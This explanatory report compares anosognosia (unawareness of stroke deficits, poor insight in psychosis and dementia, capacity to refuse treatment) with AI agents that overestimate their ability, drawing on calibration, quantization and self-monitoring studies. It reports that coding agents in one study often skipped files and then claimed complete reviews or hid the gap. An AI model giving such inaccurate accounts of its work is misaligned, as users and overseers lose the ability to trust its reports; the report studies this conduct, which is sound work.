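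Hachinski inferred this explanation from which side of the brain the stroke affected. A left-hemisphere stroke often disturbs speech, which a spouse notices at once, so these patients might arrive sooner even if every patient were fully aware of their deficits. Some later writers still present the explanation as established. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a clinical commentary, attributes late arrival to patients' failure to recognize their left-sided weakness.

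Several smaller studies have since found no clear difference in arrival. Fladt and colleagues interviewed 336 patients or witnesses in Basel, and Lagarteira analyzed 278 patients in Porto (*Stroke laterality*, 2021). Zock, Kerkhoff and colleagues interviewed 161 Dutch patients about what they did when symptoms began (*Help seeking behavior and onset-to-alarm time in patients with acute stroke*, 2016).

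| Study | Right-hemisphere strokes | Comparison group | Evidence on unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fladt and colleagues | 41% arrived after more than 4.5 hours | 42% of all other patients | None; the researchers recorded the side of the stroke instead |
| Lagarteira | Arrived after 328 minutes on average | 282 minutes (left hemisphere) | Anosognosia, combined with two related symptoms |
| Zock and colleagues | Sought help after a median of 30 minutes | 50 minutes (left hemisphere) | Patients' own reasons for not acting |

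None of these differences is statistically significant, but the studies could easily have missed a real effect. The Porto figures are compatible with right-hemisphere patients arriving anywhere from half an hour earlier to two hours later.

The side of the stroke is also a weak substitute for measuring unawareness. Suppose that 30% of right-hemisphere patients and 10% of left-hemisphere patients are unaware of their weakness, and that 60% of unaware patients arrive late, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 46% of right-hemisphere patients and 42% of left-hemisphere patients would arrive late. A study would need about 5,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. The German study was large enough, but it could not separate the effect of unawareness from that of obvious speech problems.

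Lagarteira came closer to a direct test by comparing patients with right-hemisphere strokes with each other. Those with anosognosia, extinction (missing a touch or sight on one side when there is another on the opposite side at the same time) or asomatognosia (not recognizing a limb as one's own) took no longer to reach the hospital than those without these symptoms. But the comparison doesn't separate anosognosia from the other two symptoms, and it includes only patients for whom someone had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure.

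People whose strokes nobody recognizes are missing from all such studies. *Left-Sided Strokes Are More Often Recognized Than Right-Sided Strokes* (2015) followed 13,894 people in Rotterdam and found that 57.7% of diagnosed ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) were on the left. On brain scans of 5,081 participants, only 51.9% of the areas of dead tissue were on the left. If the scans show the true balance, doctors missed about one right-sided stroke in five, even assuming they missed none on the left. This figure is rough because many of the strokes visible on scans cause no obvious symptoms. Science News' *Stroke site is often not right* reports that in the German data, the excess of left-sided cases was greatest among mild strokes, which are presumably the easiest to overlook.

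Interviews give a better idea of why people don't call. Seventy-two of Zock and colleagues' patients took no immediate action. Thirty said they had no health problem, and 18 expected the symptoms to pass. The first answer could reflect anosognosia, but someone with slight numbness might say the same. Patients who had recognized their one-sided weakness or numbness sought help after a median of 30 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for those who had not.

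One woman interviewed for *I didn't even wonder why I was on the floor* (Busetto, Stang and colleagues, 2024) knew that raising both arms is a test for stroke but did not think to apply it to herself. She lay on the floor feeling comfortably sleepy and did not sense that anything was wrong. By contrast, twelve relatives who were present when a patient's symptoms began suspected a stroke at once, and every relative who suspected one called for help immediately. How long an unaware patient waits may therefore depend mainly on whether anyone else is there. In Basel, 44% of the patients who arrived late lived alone, compared with 32% of those who arrived in time.

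Fladt and colleagues also found that "lack of awareness", by which they meant not knowing that the symptoms could be those of a stroke, raised the odds of arriving late about fourfold. A man may know that his arm is weak but blame the way he slept on it. This lack of knowledge affected 62% of the patients, far more than anosognosia could. *A retrospective analysis of time delays in patients presenting with stroke* similarly argues that anosognosia is too uncommon to explain most of the delay at a South African emergency department, where fewer than one patient in five arrived within four and a half hours. It suggests that denial may matter more.

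### Delays inside the hospital

Right-hemisphere stroke patients may lose more time after they reach a hospital than before. In *Stroke laterality bias in the management of acute ischemic stroke* (2016), a study of 141 patients, those with left- and right-hemisphere strokes arrived after similar delays, but the right-hemisphere patients then waited an average of 14 hours longer for transfer to a stroke unit. In Porto, right-hemisphere patients transferred from other hospitals for clot removal waited 454 minutes from first admission to the procedure, compared with 307 minutes for left-hemisphere patients. The two groups waited equally long after reaching the specialist center.

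Lagarteira suspects that doctors at the first hospital, who are often not neurologists, underestimate right-hemisphere strokes. The standard severity scale gives up to seven points for language problems and only two for neglect. In Di Legge and colleagues' study, patients were twice as likely to get a clot-dissolving drug if doctors had recognized their neglect. This kind of delay is the staff's error and would happen to an aware patient too. But a patient who insists that nothing is wrong also gives the doctor less information.

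### Waiting for the nurse

On a ward, the most common offer of help is an instruction to press the call button before getting up. Patients with a paralyzed leg may ignore it whether or not they are aware of the paralysis. In a study published in 2015, Haines and colleagues interviewed older patients, their caregivers and staff in Australia and found that some patients disliked asking for help or wanted to test what they could do. Some had waited too long for a nurse, and staff had not made clear to others what they were allowed to do. Patients may also forget the instruction or be embarrassed to need help with the toilet.

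Urgency alone can make a patient who is aware of their deficit get up. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above (C + V)/(B + C). Suppose that reaching the toilet is worth 1 (B), a fall is worth −10 (−C), and the patient correctly estimates a 90% chance of getting there. If a nurse usually comes within two minutes, waiting is worth almost as much as reaching the toilet alone, say 0.9 (V). The threshold is then 99%, and the patient waits. If nobody is likely to come before the patient wets the bed, waiting might be worth −1, which lowers the threshold to 82%, and the patient gets up. A nurse who came sooner would change that decision, but a lecture about the weak leg would not, because the patient already judges the risk correctly.

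These explanations are hard to separate after a fall. An embarrassed patient may say "I thought I could manage", and an unaware patient may invent a sensible reason when asked. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure awareness on admission and then record what each patient was trying to do when they got up. Byrd and colleagues noted in 2020 that most research on anosognosia came from neuropsychology and that nursing journals had not covered it, although nurses give the instruction.

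### Medication in psychosis

Psychiatrists call a patient's awareness that they have a mental illness "insight." By common estimates, insight is severely lacking in 50% to 90% of people with schizophrenia and about 40% of people with bipolar disorder. *Complexities of competency and informed consent* describes how someone who cannot see that they are sick may refuse medication, get worse, and end up homeless or in prison.

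People with poor insight tend to take their medication less reliably. When Velligan and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of people with serious mental illness in 2017, poor insight was a main reason for not taking medication in 20 of them. Other main reasons were drug or alcohol misuse (13 studies), a negative attitude to medication (11) and side effects (10). These counts show that the link is common but don't measure its strength. Patients who take no medication may also lose insight as their psychosis returns, so poor insight could be both a cause and a result of not taking medication.

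Some of the association is also built into the measurements. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David proposed an influential definition of insight with three parts: recognizing that one has a mental illness, recognizing unusual experiences as symptoms, and accepting treatment. On a scale that includes the third part, a patient who refuses a drug scores lower because of the refusal, so the score will predict refusal even if beliefs about the illness have no effect. Similarly, in research on brain injury, Prigatano and Sherer define "clinically significant" unawareness partly by the harmful choices it produces, including failure to take part in treatment. This definition may help clinicians decide whom to treat, but a study that used it could not test whether unawareness causes refusal.

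Answering that question requires scales that measure beliefs about the illness separately from attitudes to treatment. Such scales would also identify patients who agree that they have schizophrenia but stop taking the drug because it makes them tired or causes weight gain, and patients who reject the diagnosis but take the drug because it helps them sleep.

### Whether poor insight is anosognosia

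Xavier Amador, an American psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that poor insight in schizophrenia is usually a deficit caused by the illness, much like unawareness of paralysis. In both conditions, patients can go on believing that nothing is wrong despite years of contrary evidence, and may defend the belief with strange explanations. Some people with schizophrenia are also unaware of involuntary movements caused by their medication. This is one of the stronger arguments for his view, because anyone can see the movements without first accepting a psychiatric theory.

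Critics reply that most of what counts as poor insight has no such independent check. An examiner can ask a patient to raise a paralyzed arm, but no blood test or scan establishes that a person has schizophrenia. Insight scales therefore largely measure agreement with the clinician. Someone who hears voices may have considered the diagnosis and decided that trauma or religion explains the voices better. Others may understand the diagnosis and reject it because they could lose a job over it. A person can be wrong about their diagnosis without having a brain deficit, and sometimes the psychiatrist is wrong.

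Insight in psychosis correlates only weakly with performance on cognitive tests. A 2006 meta-analysis by Aleman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation. This doesn't refute Amador, because a brain-based deficit might not show up on general cognitive tests. But clinicians can't assume from so weak a correlation that a particular patient disagrees with them because of brain damage.

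The critics' most serious worry is that if the label makes refusing treatment a symptom, nothing the patient says against the treatment can count as a reason, and the more firmly they object, the sicker they appear. Amador's own clinical advice is much less coercive than this suggests, and it can work whichever side is right about the cause. He tells relatives to stop arguing about the diagnosis, listen to what the person wants, and look for a goal that treatment would serve, such as keeping a job or staying out of hospital.

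Insight can also bring risks. Pia and colleagues describe a contribution by Kotzé and Roos on the complex relationship between anosognosia and suicide risk in schizophrenia. Someone who accepts the diagnosis may come to believe that the life they had planned is over, so a clinician who improves a patient's insight has to watch for despair.

### Care at home

Help for a person with dementia often means a care worker who cooks, supervises medication or assists with washing. A man who believes he still cooks for himself may send the worker away, and his daughter may then have to cut her working hours to cook for him. His refusal shifts the work to someone who finds it harder to refuse, which may be one reason anosognosia adds to the cost of informal care in Alzheimer's disease.

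Relatives may be distressed as well as overworked. Pia and colleagues describe a study by Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues in which anosognosia contributed to caregivers' distress across several kinds of dementia, together with deficits in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. A patient with both problems may not realize that they need help or that the person helping them is exhausted. The association does not show that refusing services caused the distress, and it may partly reflect harsher ratings by exhausted caregivers.

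Relatives may stop mentioning the patient's problems. Prigatano and Sherer report that families of people with brain injuries often say the patient will make life difficult for them at home if they keep bringing the problems up. The researchers associate this reaction with denial more than with neurological unawareness. In either case, a doctor who asks the patient and spouse together whether they need help may hear that everything is fine.

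In dementia, as in psychosis, refusing help is not good evidence of unawareness. A person may know that they struggle to wash but not want a stranger to see them undressed, or they may be unable to pay for help. They may accept a care worker of the same sex, or a cleaner at first, without any change in what they believe about their abilities.

### Capacity and overriding a refusal

Whether others may override a refusal depends largely on the patient's decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors commonly assess four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. Anosognosia mainly damages appreciation. A patient may be able to explain what a stroke is and what a clot-dissolving drug does, but refuse the drug because they don't believe they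 have had a stroke.

A person who cannot make one decision may still be able to make others. The 89-year-old woman who knew that her left hand and leg were weak but insisted that she could climb stairs could not properly weigh a plan to live alone in a house with an upstairs bedroom. That belief has no bearing on whether she takes a blood pressure tablet or whom she trusts with her money. Even her decision about the house might not depend on it. A doctor could ask where she would want to live if she turned out to be unable to climb stairs. If she would still choose her own home and sleep in the living room, the false belief is not the reason for her choice.

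Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales are presumed to have capacity unless someone shows that they lack it, and an unwise decision is not enough to show this. An earlier case, *Re C*, concerned a man with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital who believed that he had had a great international career in medicine. He developed gangrene in one foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without amputation at 15%. He refused the amputation, saying that he would rather die with two feet than live with one. In 1993 the High Court found that he understood the treatment well enough to refuse it, despite his beliefs about his career. The court forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent, and he survived.

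The case for overriding a refusal is strongest in an emergency, when waiting would have the same effect as accepting the refusal. In a position statement on acute stroke, Sattin, Chiong and colleagues conclude that doctors may in some cases presume consent if the patient lacks capacity and has no advance directive or surrogate, such as a close relative, to consult. The presumption is that most people would want to avoid a disability, and an hour spent seeking certainty could greatly reduce the benefit of treatment. But clot-dissolving drugs can also cause bleeding in the brain, so the argument weakens as the expected benefit falls, and it fails if the patient is known to have rejected such treatment while well.

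Overriding a refusal that lasts for months is harder to justify, because there is time to persuade the person, change the offer, or wait for awareness to return. Compulsion also has to continue for as long as the refusal does. If someone with dementia sends care workers away, the least intrusive remedy might be to disconnect the gas cooker. Moving them to a care home against their will would need a much stronger justification, and would be difficult to defend if the main danger were an untidy house.

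Many legal systems make an exception for mental illness to the rule that competent patients may refuse treatment. English law allows doctors to give a detained patient psychiatric medication without consent, even if the patient has the capacity to refuse it. The same patient could refuse an amputation, as *Re C* shows. Defenders of such laws point to the danger to the patient and others, and to patients who are later grateful. Critics consider the laws discriminatory because nobody may force a competent patient with heart disease to take tablets.

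Compulsion is also hard to justify if it does not work. The OCTET trial (2013) randomly assigned 333 patients with psychosis who were leaving hospital in England to either a community treatment order or a much shorter period of supervised leave. For months, the order let doctors recall patients who did not cooperate. Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. The trial found no benefit from prolonging compulsion, but it does not show what would have happened without any, because both groups spent some time under it.

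## AI agents that attempt tasks they cannot do

AI agents often attempt tasks that they will not complete correctly. Researchers can measure this mistake more precisely than unawareness in patients, because they can give one agent hundreds of tasks and run automatic tests to see which ones it completed.

The agents in these experiments run on models released between 2024 and 2026. Models improved so much over those years that older models' success rates are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Overconfidence may persist despite these improvements, because people tend to give more capable agents harder tasks.

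### Estimates before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short programming tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. They showed each task to a model and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt, warning that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model write the code. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

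Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail better than chance. More capable models are not reliably better at assessing themselves. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which is the text that newer models write to work through a problem before they answer. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task in its reasoning and then judged finished work instead of making a forecast. But people normally use these models with reasoning switched on, so the results may not describe how well they judge tasks in ordinary use.

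### Contracts that charge for failure

In the second experiment, each model received nine $1 coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. After each contract it accepted, it learned whether its code was correct and how much money it had made so far. All the earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The instructions also told the model that failing a contract it had accepted meant it had been overconfident and should be more careful.

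Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so that each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. They ran each model on all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts.

A model breaks even on average if it accepts every contract or declines every contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is 0.5 × (*a* − *b*) dollars. Overconfidence reduces this profit by pushing both shares toward 1. Even a model that is always more confident on solvable contracts than on unsolvable ones earns nothing on average if it accepts them all.

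Only some models learned from their failures. GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and its estimates of its chances fell only slightly, but it stopped accepting contracts it gave a middling chance of success. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, and even after repeated failures each still predicted success on more than half of the contracts.

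Barkan and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models had made bad decisions or reasonable decisions from bad estimates. For each model, they worked out the cut-off, meaning the lowest estimated chance of success at which it would accept a task, after it had made or lost a given amount of money. At these stakes, a model maximizing average profit would accept any task it gave itself more than a 50% chance of completing. The models' cut-offs were higher, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion.

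The cut-offs also show how much a model values money. At its cut-off *p*, a model with *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so *u*(*w*) = *p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1), where *u* is the value it places on a total. The researchers applied this equation repeatedly to work out *u* for every total. In every model, *u* rose steadily with the total, as it would for a rational decision maker. They concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, and that the inflated estimates caused the models to accept contracts they should have declined.

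This conclusion is plausible but not quite proven. Each model wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, which could have made the two more consistent. A high cut-off for accepting could also mean either that a model had learned to discount its own inflated estimates or that it took them at face value but was risk-averse.

The choice of tasks limits what the contracts show about self-knowledge. Every model could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others, so a model needed only to judge how hard a task was for models in general, without knowing its own particular strengths. Telling such extremes apart should also be easier than judging tasks of intermediate difficulty, where an agent's own limits matter most.

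### Estimates during the work

The third experiment used longer tasks, in which an agent repaired a fault in a real software project by editing its files and running commands. Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 such tasks from the SWE-bench Verified collection. An agent could take up to 70 actions per task, and it estimated its chance of success after each one and again after submitting its work.

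Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing a task than after their first action. Models that used reasoning did no better than the others.

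The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Their estimates therefore separated the two kinds of task best early on, before their confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Someone monitoring these agents would have been worse informed if they had waited for more evidence, at least until the agents submitted their work. When asked to reflect on their submitted work, several of the agents were much better at telling successes from failures.

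SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said that models had seen some of its problems in training, and that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Such tests make justified confidence look like overconfidence, so Barkan and colleagues may have overestimated the gap. Faulty tests don't easily explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, because the researchers compared earlier and later estimates with the same test results.

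### Three models on harder tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the one that did the work. Depending on the test, it saw only the task and the project's files before the work began, part of the record while the work was under way, or the finished changes. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate also assessed some of the finished work.

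| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were too high on average and poor at identifying failures. Before the work began, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. When the reviewing agents could see the finished changes, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, and GPT's interval after the work (0.46 to 0.70) includes 0.5, the score for random guessing. Still, access to the finished code should have made the reviewers' estimates much better than the forecasts, and it did not.

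The agents were also more prone to overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all the methods, they estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, and less than a 30% chance for only 11% of those that succeeded. A user who checked only the work the agent doubted would therefore miss most of the failures.

During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points. Claude's average dropped to 17%, below its true success rate, and a fresh agent that saw only the finished changes then put the average at 61%. Stopping Claude whenever its confidence fell would have ended nearly all its successful attempts as well as the failures. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 halfway through.

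Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite in Claude Sonnet models, which became more confident as they worked. One possible reason is that Barkan's team questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent look for signs of confusion in the record. An observer with those instructions may become more doubtful as the record gets longer, however well the work is going. The tasks were also harder and the Claude model was different.

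Favoring their own work cannot be the main reason agents are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's changes on 25 tasks, and the ratings were too high in every combination. GPT rated its own changes 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, by 19 points.

The estimating agents could read files but not run code, which made the test harder than everyday use, where a coding agent can normally run a project's existing tests and see some of its mistakes. The results therefore show how poorly these models judged code by reading it. An agent that can run its code should have a better basis for its estimates.

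### Reviewers told to look for bugs

The reviewers who had to look for bugs were 13 to 15 percentage points less overconfident with all three models. In one failed attempt, an agent added a missing identifier to a list in the code of Open Library, an online book catalog. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its results, and gave the change a 25% chance.

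The instruction was less useful on average than that example suggests. A reviewer can become less overconfident by finding real faults or by giving every piece of work a lower estimate. To distinguish between the two, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell for successful and failed attempts. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so the instruction had only made it more pessimistic.

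A simple statistical correction reduced the average gap between GPT's estimates and the actual results to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review and 0.42 for the ordinary one. The researchers used a formula that adjusts each raw estimate but leaves the ranking of the tasks unchanged. GPT ranked the tasks so poorly that well-calibrated estimates would mostly be close to 35% and give the user little help in choosing which work to check.

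The other two models may have found real faults, because their estimates fell more for failures than for successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). Their AUROC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Agreement between models is also a weak safeguard. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

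### When doubt becomes informative

An agent might recognize failure only after a halfway check but before it gives its answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' confidence during tasks that require many web searches. They tested five models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on 646 difficult questions. The agents attempted each question eight times and gave a confidence score at every step.

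Halfway through a task, the average AUROC was at most 0.60 for every measure of uncertainty, including several calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. It was still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete. At the final step, the AUROC for the agents' stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining several measures did not give an earlier warning.

The agents were also badly overconfident. At the halfway point, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. These final estimates were still too high to take at face value, but they were useful for ranking answers.

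Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried and dropped several searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right man and 95% when it had checked the details. The early estimates were about searches it later abandoned, so they had little to do with the final answer. In one of the three sets of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction.

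Confidence was almost unrelated to success before an agent's last change of direction, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps afterward, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation that changes of direction affect how well confidence predicts success, but the agent has also gathered more evidence by then, so the correlation would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

Warnings came earlier with coding agents. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands. Halfway through, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. The agents changed direction less often than in the web searches, perhaps because the files they had already changed limited what they could do next. Early warnings are also more valuable here, since a bad edit may be harder to undo than a bad search.

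These results, with final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on Terminal-Bench, are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64 halfway through coding tasks and 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. The two studies used different tasks and models, but they also gave the agents different evidence. Li and colleagues' agents ran commands and saw the results, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read. Similarly, a patient will probably judge a weak leg better after trying to lift it than after looking at it.

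Since confidence was most informative at the end of a web search, Li and colleagues compared two ways of using it. One method made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped below 80%. The other let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models and on all three sets of questions. Restarting works for web searches because an abandoned search usually leaves nothing to undo, but it would not be enough for an agent that had already deleted a file.

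### Training agents to predict failure

The experiments so far relied mostly on instructions, but an agent can also learn from its own results to forecast whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simple text-based tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It later received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

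This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% receives 0.36 when it succeeds and 0.96 when it fails, for an average of 0.84. An agent that states 90% receives 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.35. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has no direct reason to give an honest estimate.

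Hathidara tried four versions of the training on the household tasks. The average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without a noticeable change in how many tasks the agent completed. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to report lower confidence overall, with its average falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because the agent's attempts usually failed, a model that gave the same low number every time would also have looked well calibrated.

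Discrimination improved less. AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps in which the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

An agent can achieve this by recognizing difficult tasks or by noticing that a particular attempt is going badly. To separate these abilities, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the household tasks, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell them apart. The agent had learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, often from the first step, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In the terms used for patients, training improved its anticipatory awareness but not its emergent awareness.

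An agent that knows which tasks it will fail could still hand them to someone else, but that knowledge would not help when it makes an avoidable mistake on a task it can normally do. In a second set of text games, training did improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, but only in the early steps. The models were small, the games were simple, and each version of the household training was run only once, so it is unclear whether the most capable agents would respond the same way.

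### Models that do not report their own degradation

In all these experiments, the agent may never have had the ability it overestimated, whereas anosognosia involves a loss. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) looked for a closer parallel by deliberately degrading models to see whether the models could detect the decline. They used quantization, which saves memory by storing each of a model's internal numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, but can make the model perform worse.

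Researchers compressed four models from 2024 and 2025 that had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. They asked each version whether it had any abnormality, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its numbers used, with 240 wordings of each question. The 8-bit versions answered much like the uncompressed models. Only some 4-bit versions reported compression more often, and the answers varied so much between compression methods that the researchers saw no sign of real awareness.

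Izawa and colleagues also showed the models text that the models had written while compressed. Some patients with anosognosia recover awareness after watching themselves on video, but reading their own text did not help the models. The text contained almost no evidence of compression. A simple classifier trained to identify which version had written it was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

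By contrast, a similar classifier with access to the models' internal activity identified the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions with nearly 100% accuracy from the first compressed layer through the middle layers. Its accuracy dropped in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%. The models therefore contained information about their compression but did not use it in their answers.

With training, models could report some of this information. Izawa and colleagues trained a small add-on that worked with all three versions of a model, using the same questions for each so that the wording couldn't reveal which version was being asked. The models soon reported their number of bits with 100% accuracy. But the add-on failed when the researchers used a different compression method, or even changed one setting of the same method, because it had learned to recognize particular traces rather than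 compression in general. Similarly, a clinician would be unlikely to consider a patient aware of weakness if they could report it only after one type of stroke.

How closely this resembles anosognosia depends on how much ability the models had lost. The main 8-bit versions' scores on two general tests changed by no more than 0.4 points, so a model that failed to report this compression had hardly any deficit to notice and was not overestimating itself. At the other extreme, one 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B lost 43 of its 69 points on one of the tests.

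The questions also differ from the ones that reveal anosognosia. Doctors ask patients whether they can raise an arm, whereas asking a model about its number of bits is more like asking a patient which part of the brain the stroke damaged. A better test of unawareness would be to ask a badly degraded model to predict its score, then compare the prediction with the result. A model that still expected 69 points after falling to 26 would be making a mistake close to the patient's. Izawa and colleagues point out that anosognosia comes from damage to the brain's ability to monitor itself, while the models probably never had an equivalent ability.

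### Evidence on more recent models

Models released in 2026 still often guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge and lets a model decline to answer. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. It calls this the "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" is a clearer name. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10 has a guessing rate of 75%.

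*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives guessing rates for two of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro was also more overconfident about its coding. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed 38 percentage points less often than Gemini 3 Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a much lower rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm published figures for newer Google and Anthropic models in October and for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

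| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92% | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 58% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |

Developers can evidently make their models guess much less, but not all have. Google's models improved most. OpenAI's rate rose again between September and November, and Anthropic's changed little over about a year. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, so small differences may not be meaningful.

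A low guessing rate does not make a model competent. The lowest rate in one set of results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declines almost every question it cannot answer correctly. The rate can also make an accurate model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in those results, at 67%, and a score of 43, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 24% of its answers were therefore wrong, which makes its guessing rate nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. A model with half its accuracy and a guessing rate of 50% would give more wrong answers.

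A model may guess because it is overconfident, or because training has rewarded it for answering even when it has little confidence, and the guessing rate does not distinguish between these causes. Recalling a fact is also different from working on a software project for an hour. The rates show that some current models often answer when they should decline, but not whether agents built on them still expect to complete tasks they will fail.

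More direct evidence on recent agents comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The Tara Research Team asked coding agents built on eight leading commercial models and four with downloadable weights to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. In 67.9% of the reviews, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it claimed to have finished or did not mention the gap, so more than half of all reviews ended in a misleading report.

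We cannot tell from the record why these reports were wrong. An agent may have lost track of which files it had read, much as some patients report movements they never made, or it may have produced the kind of report that users usually like. Either way, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. When agents were required to divide the work among several helpers, they covered more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were also misleading.

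## AI agents that do not ask for help or stop

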